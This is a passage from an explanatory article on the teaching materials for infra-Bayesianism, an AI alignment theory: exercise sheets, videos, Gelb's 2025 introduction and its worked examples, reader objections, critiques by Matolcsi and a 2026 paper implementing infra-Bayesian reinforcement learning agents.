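Appel argued that people get better feedback and remember more by working through problems and proofs than by slogging through the old posts. Appel also acknowledged that the exercises were uneven in difficulty and short on motivation and philosophy, much as a functional analysis textbook assumes its readers want to learn functional analysis. Feedback on the exercises was sparse because giving useful feedback required working through all of them.

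The comments under the published sheet show that a few people engaged with it, but not how many finished. One person posted complete solutions on a blog in the style of the Moore method, in which students prove a course's theorems themselves, and asked readers to "nitpick them to death". Another found a shorter proof for part of problem 3. Others reported misprints and a missing condition in the definition of a vector space.

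In the most serious complaint, a commenter asked for a link to a guide to writing proofs, because readers without a mathematical background might get hopelessly stuck or believe they had proved something when they had not. The answers to problems 1 to 7 contain such a mistaken proof, even though their writer is clearly comfortable with proofs.

This solver also proves that a line or plane can separate a closed convex set S from a point v outside it. The solver moves the origin to the point of S closest to v, picks another member w, and projects v onto the line through 0 and w. The solver then claims that the projection lies in S if it is no further from 0 than w is, but this holds only if the projection is on the same side of 0 as w. For example, suppose S is the interval from −2 to 0, with v = 1 and w = −2. The projection of v is 1, which is closer to 0 than w but outside S. The conclusion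 is still true, and the repair is short because only a projection on w's side needs ruling out. A person working alone could easily miss this error, which a teacher would probably catch.

The same solver did only part of problem 4 and did not write out problem 7, expecting to learn little from repeating earlier arguments in a more general setting. This is a reasonable way to save time, but the solver may miss where those arguments fail. For example, the bonus proof finds a closest point using a fact about closed and bounded sets that does not hold in infinite-dimensional function spaces. One-dimensional pictures are still a good guide there, but some proofs need new tools.

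Diffractor and colleagues called further sheets "upcoming" but said that polished versions would depend on feedback. Appel promised to publish the unpolished ones otherwise. Neither kind seems to have appeared on the Alignment Forum, where the listing for Diffractor and colleagues still showed only Part 1 in June 2026. A longer collection of exercises did exist, and Appel had been sending people links to it before Part 1 was published. The missing parts matter because Part 1 stops well short of the decision theory and learning guarantees that attract many people to the subject. Part 1 still gets recommended, and *lessons from an ambitious alignment program* (2025) includes it in the planned starting materials for a future course.

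### Videos and school-level exercises

Later in September 2022, Parker and Garrod also released a video series for beginners, which supplies much of the motivation that the problems lack. The first four videos cover background topics so that viewers don't have to stop to look things up. The later ones explain infra-Bayesianism, its place in Kosoy's wider research programme, and PreDCA, an alignment protocol that Kosoy was still revising. Parker and Garrod expected parts of the PreDCA video to go out of date almost at once, but wanted a concrete example of how the theory might be used. Kosoy checked parts 5 to 8 for accuracy.

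The two makers reported spending about 400 hours between them learning the theory, mostly by working through the original exercises together and then polishing them. Writing, filming and editing took about 320 more. If the videos saved each viewer 20 hours, as in the invented example earlier, 16 viewers would together save as much time as the production took, and 36 would save as much as the full 720 hours. The larger figure overstates the time spent on the videos a little, because the 400 hours also produced the polished exercise sheet and two people who understood the theory. But somebody has to learn the theory before making an explainer, and in this case the learning took longer than the production.

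Someone who asked whether the videos would spoil the problems was told that the videos are far less technical and that watching them first would help. Without the overview they give, the sheet can feel like a large, abstract problem set with no connection to alignment. The sheet ends with a short conceptual explanation that people who don't want to watch a long video series can read before starting.

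An introduction by CharlesRW, another forum writer, is pitched near the level of a high-school probability class. It has simple exercises for practising calculations, with answers at the back. CharlesRW posted it "80%-baked", while still writing the answers, and warned that it might contain mistakes and blanks.

Working out p(0.8) = 0.65 is a calculation of this kind. It can quickly correct a wrong picture, though it does not teach anyone to prove the duality theorem. One example is the misreading in Kirchner's explainer, where a larger constant seems to give a guess more influence. If the constant in (0.5, 0.25) rises to 0.5, the second line becomes 0.5x + 0.5, which is never below x when x is at most 1, so the second a-measure never determines the worst case. A reader can check this in a minute, provided the answer key is correct.

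### Rediscovery and worked examples

Education research partly supports Appel's preference for doing over reading. *Active Learning Increases Student Performance in Science, Engineering, and Mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) pooled 225 studies that compared active learning with traditional lectures in undergraduate courses. Active learning raised scores on exams and concept tests by 0.47 standard deviations, and average failure rates were about 22% with active learning and 34% with lectures. But the active learners had instructors and classmates, and they were compared with students listening to lectures, who are less active than someone working through a proof in the 2020 sequence with pen and paper.

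For beginners, studying solved problems often works better than solving them. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* and found that worked examples had an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. The figure for active learning is similar, but the two can't be compared directly because the comparison groups differ. Most of this research concerns standard school and college topics, where teachers know which methods a student needs, whereas a reader of *Infra-Exercises* has to find an argument as well as carry out a method.

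The research closest to the sheet's design is probably on discovery learning, in which students work out ideas for themselves. Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues analysed 164 studies in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011). Students who had to discover things without help scored 0.38 standard deviations lower than students who received explicit instruction. Students who had guidance, such as feedback and worked examples, scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than those taught in other ways. This suggests that the proof sketches and definitions Parker, Garrod and Larsen added matter a good deal, and that the lack of a guide to writing proofs was a real shortcoming.

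How much help a person needs depends on what they already know. A mathematics graduate who has never heard of an a-measure already knows how to write proofs, and may learn a lot from reinventing the theory. Someone who has never written a proof would have to learn that as well as the theory, and would do better to begin with calculations that come with answers. None of these studies tested adults learning research mathematics alone from a PDF, so we can't use their effect sizes to predict how much anyone will gain from the sheet. Appel's plan for group work would have provided some of the feedback that students get in a classroom. A person working alone has the proof sketches and any solutions others have posted.

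## The new introduction, and what the teaching materials have achieved

Between May and December 2025, Brittany Gelb published *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, five posts that teach the theory from the beginning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, commissioned the project, and Gelb continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. In a note at the top of their 2020 sequence, Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend that newcomers start with Gelb's posts instead, though they point out that some of the sequence's results appear nowhere else.

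The new introduction is about as long as the old one. According to the reading times on the forum's tag page for infra-Bayesianism, Gelb's five posts take 79 minutes and the first three posts of 2020 take 82. These times don't reflect how often a reader gets stuck. Both sequences put most proofs in separate posts, which take 24 minutes to read for Gelb's sequence and more than two and a half hours for the 2020 posts.

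The biggest change is the order of topics. The 2020 sequence introduces its most general objects in the second post, before any decision theory. Gelb motivates the theory, reviews ordinary reinforcement learning, and then uses only credal sets for two posts, leaving the more general objects and the Newcomb-like problems for last.

### How Gelb prepares infra-regret

The opening post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows what can go wrong when the truth is not among a learner's hypotheses. The learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and predicts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles near ½, which is tolerable. If the runs instead double in length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on), the prediction never settles. After the first seven flips, for example, the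 learner gives heads a probability of (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 2/3, and the next eight flips are all tails.

In the second example, Omega, a powerful predictor, asks one of two yes-no questions. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so betting looks slightly profitable to him. But Bob is right about both questions only ¼ of the time, so ¾ of the time Omega can ask one he gets wrong. He loses an average of $0.475 per round (0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, so she refuses to bet.

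The second post, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, contains almost no infra-Bayesianism. It uses a bird that steps on levers to get seeds, and defines the bird's regret as its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any policy achieves in the same environment. The third post then changes one ingredient at a time:

| Ordinary version | Infra-Bayesian version |
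| --- | --- |
| An environment and a policy together give one distribution over histories | A law and a policy together give a credal set of such distributions |
| Expected loss | Highest expected loss in the credal set |
| Regret: a policy's expected loss minus the lowest achievable | The same subtraction, with worst-case losses |
| Bayesian regret: average regret under a prior over environments | Infra-regret: average regret under a prior over laws |

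To use invented numbers, suppose the bird has two levers and loses 1 whenever no seeds come out. Under one hypothesis, the left lever fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 and the right lever with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Under the other hypothesis, these ranges are swapped. Always stepping on the left lever has a worst-case loss of 0.4 under the first hypothesis. No policy can guarantee a lower loss, so the regret is 0. Under the second hypothesis, the worst-case loss is 0.9 and the lowest achievable is still 0.4, so the regret is 0.5. If the prior gives each hypothesis half the weight, the infra-regret is 0.25.

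A bird that tries both levers for a while and then sticks with the better one can bring its long-run regret close to 0 under both hypotheses. It doesn't need to learn the exact probabilities, which may keep changing within their ranges.

Gelb prepares the proofs in the same way. The second post shows that an optimal policy exists because the set of policies is compact and the expected loss is continuous, and the third post repeats this argument for laws. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* also uses compactness, in a lemma showing that a credal set always contains a worst distribution. Credal sets have to be closed because the agent's losses might otherwise approach a worst case that no member of the set reaches.

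### Decision processes and blackmail

The fourth post, *Crisp supra decision processes*, adds credal sets to Markov decision processes, the standard model in which each action moves the world from one state to another with known probabilities. In Gelb's example, conservationists decide each year whether to protect a tiger population from poachers. With protection, the chance of extinction is 0.06. Without it, the chance is known only to be between 0.08 and 0.2, because it depends on conditions that are hard to measure.

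Suppose extinction costs 100 and a year of protection costs 10 (both figures are invented). Protection then has an expected cost of 10 + 6 = 16. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 20 in the worst case, so the minimax rule recommends protection. Someone who replaced the range with its midpoint, 0.14, would calculate an expected cost of 14 for doing nothing and leave the tigers unprotected.

Gelb also shows that such a process is a zero-sum game in which Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set after each action. This is a good part of the translation into game theory that Wentworth wanted in 2023, and it is useful in practice because regret bounds for these games also apply to the process. An existing algorithm had a bound that grows as E^(2/3), where E is the number of episodes. Appel and Kosoy improved this to √E. For a million episodes, E^(2/3) is 10,000 and √E is 1,000. When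 Gelb wrote, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the √E rate.

In the last post, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a contradiction, such as an agent doing something that a perfect predictor said it would not do. Contradictions add no loss, so Murphy avoids them. This has the same effect as the Nirvana trick without infinite rewards.

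One of the examples is XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows about the termites and can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. The table gives the owner's expected loss for each prediction that Murphy might choose:

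| Policy | Prediction: pays | Prediction: refuses | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The $0 arises because an owner who is predicted to refuse gets a letter only if there are termites. If that owner then pays, the payment contradicts the prediction, which removes the termite loss from the calculation. Murphy therefore predicts payment for an owner who pays, and refusing comes out $990 better. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that there are no termites. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing here, but it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

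Larsen's explainer used an infinite reward, so any chance of a mistaken prediction was enough to fix the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Gelb's version drops the infinite reward, so the right policy comes out ahead only after the agent has faced the problem many times. If a false prediction has a 1% chance of leading to a contradiction each time, the agent avoids contradiction for 100 rounds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 500 rounds with probability below 1%.

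### Objections in the comments

One reader called the first post the best explanation of the subject they had seen. Another questioned its claim that a learner cannot handle hypotheses more complex than itself, and gave an example. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group of points or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose the graph can tell them apart by choosing one in which every point connects to every other. The function then returns the number of points in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that the example is valid but such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely anyone could write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

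The most pointed question was about infra-regret, which averages over laws, takes the worst case within each law, and then averages over outcomes. A reader asked why anyone should assign probabilities to laws if the point of the theory is that some uncertainty has no probabilities. Kosoy replied that the average over laws is optional and that the published papers bound the regret for each law separately. The average can also be interpreted naturally as giving more weight to simpler descriptions of the world. The true world is outside the agent's hypotheses, but a coarser description of it may be among them.

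Vinayak Pathak suggested keeping ordinary regret and putting the credal set over environments instead. The reply was that this doesn't address non-realizability. Pathak's measure still compares the agent with the best policy for each fully described environment, so it gives no guarantee about an environment that is not among those considered.

Some comments corrected a formula for total loss that covered only a special case and a sentence that named the wrong distance measure. A reader also wanted Gelb to state openly that the loss depends only on what the agent does and observes, which probably excludes most humans, "who don't stop caring about their children when blindfolded".

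A commenter on the last post mentioned that the sequence does not discuss updating. That is a large omission for anyone who wants to understand a-measures. The omission fits Kosoy's view that learning algorithms matter more than a good update rule, but it means some readers still have to go back to the 2020 posts.

### Explaining a theory that keeps changing

Appel realized early on that explanations of the theory would go out of date, and began a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and change whenever the theory did. A reader asked for a public version to use in a curriculum. The forum's tag page doesn't list such a textbook, but Gelb's sequence now serves much of the same purpose.

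Lorxus ran into the same problem. When a reader of his 28-page explainer asked for a version in very plain words, Lorxus doubted that it still made sense, because the foundations had "been changed a bunch". He offered a short piece on the motivation instead.

Some parts of an explainer go out of date faster than others. Shimi's map of the 2020 posts lists definitions by number, but several of the defined objects have since been renamed. Belief functions are now called laws, and crisp infradistributions are called credal sets. Gelb also uses losses where the older explainers use rewards, so the worst case is now a maximum. Larsen's payoff tables have lasted better, because replacing the infinite payoffs with contradictions changes none of his conclusions about the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Anyone explaining an unfinished theory should probably put most of their effort into examples like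 these.

A commenter under Abram Demski's job advertisement wrote that they had forgotten or never understood some technical parts of the logical induction paper, but that a short version or a talk conveys the main idea. The idea is that no efficient trader can make unlimited money by betting against the agent's beliefs while risking only a limited amount. Infra-Bayesianism has an equally short summary, "plan for the worst distribution in a set", but this describes an older idea and leaves out what the theory adds about learning. There still seems to be no short article that includes this addition. Matolcsi's prize-winning explainer has no mathematics, and Gelb's first post stops before it defines a credal set.

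### Who learned the theory, and what they did next

Someone later asked under Demski's advertisement whether it had led to a hire who then produced anything, and the full reply was "Yes". That could refer to Gelb's sequence, since MIRI commissioned it and Demski worked there. But Gelb does not mention the advertisement in the acknowledgements, and other people were producing explainers and exercises in the meantime.

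Kosoy also released recorded lectures for trainees in October 2024. Gelb found the lecture on Newcomb-like problems very helpful in writing the last post. Here one teaching material clearly improved another, though Gelb could also ask Kosoy questions directly.

David Matolcsi learned the theory well enough to criticise it, and in February 2023 he published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and a technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He concludes in the companion that the general guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", although the theory may still bring researchers closer to good ones. He devised some of the companion's examples of the limits of infra-Bayesian learning himself.

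Matolcsi's main doubt is about non-realizability. He suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent, like a Bayesian one, would need infeasibly detailed hypotheses to perform well, in which case the theory moves the problem without solving it. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy's answer is that real agents would only approximate the infra-Bayesian ideal, but understanding it should still tell us useful things about them. This does not settle the matter, because how much the ideal tells us depends on how closely real agents approximate it.

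Two months later, on the same day in April, Matolcsi published the explainer that won Wentworth's contest and another criticism. The criticism concerns the monotonicity principle, which prevents an agent in Kosoy's physicalist version of the theory from counting any running computation as bad. In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version without this principle. Distillation can be useful without winning converts, since a critic wrote one of the best introductions.

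Other people have also moved between explaining and research. Lorxus entered a prize competition for work on Kosoy's research programme within two months of publishing his explainer. Viktoria Malyasova, who tested the exercises, later wrote about a game-theory problem connected with the programme. But Malyasova had already written about related mathematics, and nobody has recorded how much the exercises helped.

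The broadest evidence of uptake is *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026), which presents the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Its fifteen authors worked through SPAR, which Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) describe in *SPAR Spring 2026* as a part-time, remote programme of three-month projects. Fourteen were participants, most of them at universities, and the fifteenth, Paul Rapoport, was their mentor. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author.

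The agent stores a finite list of a-measures, updates them with the constants included, and chooses by the worst case. With only one a-measure, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, it correctly takes one box when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

In another test, one arm of a gambling machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every turn, so past results don't help predict them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it averages 0.3 less per turn than the first arm would, so its ordinary regret keeps growing. An agent that always pulled the first arm could fall 0.5 short. By Gelb's definition, the infra-Bayesian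 agent's regret is 0, because no policy can guarantee more than 0.4. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

The last experiment shows what caution costs. In "risky" worlds, the arm that usually pays more occasionally costs 1,000. The Bayesian agents here always pull the arm that looks best:

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret |
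| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret is about 100 times that of the Bayesian with a good prior. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull in those worlds, so the agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm.

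The paper shows that a group of newcomers with a mentor can implement a-measures and the update rule in working code within a few months. This is progress, since in 2022 Demski could not confidently apply the concepts after repeated study, although the group used only the finite case. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Gelb, because the paper cites Gelb's posts for the motivation and some of the theory but cites the 2020 sequence for the update rule.

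The Moonshot Alignment Program, a course of up to five weeks on hard alignment problems, shows how difficult such material is to prepare. According to *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, 298 people applied, about half of them with PhDs, but only about 15 took part. Most of the drop had little to do with the teaching materials. The programme started two weeks late and was disorganised, partly because the organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and turned out to be the only person who could write it.

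The research guides also caused some of the delay. The organiser had expected a high-level guide to each topic to be fairly easy to write, but even the more technical members of the team first had to read a lot and learn a lot of mathematics. Next time, the organiser plans to start with a reading list that links to Gelb's sequence, and to ask experienced researchers for help earlier.
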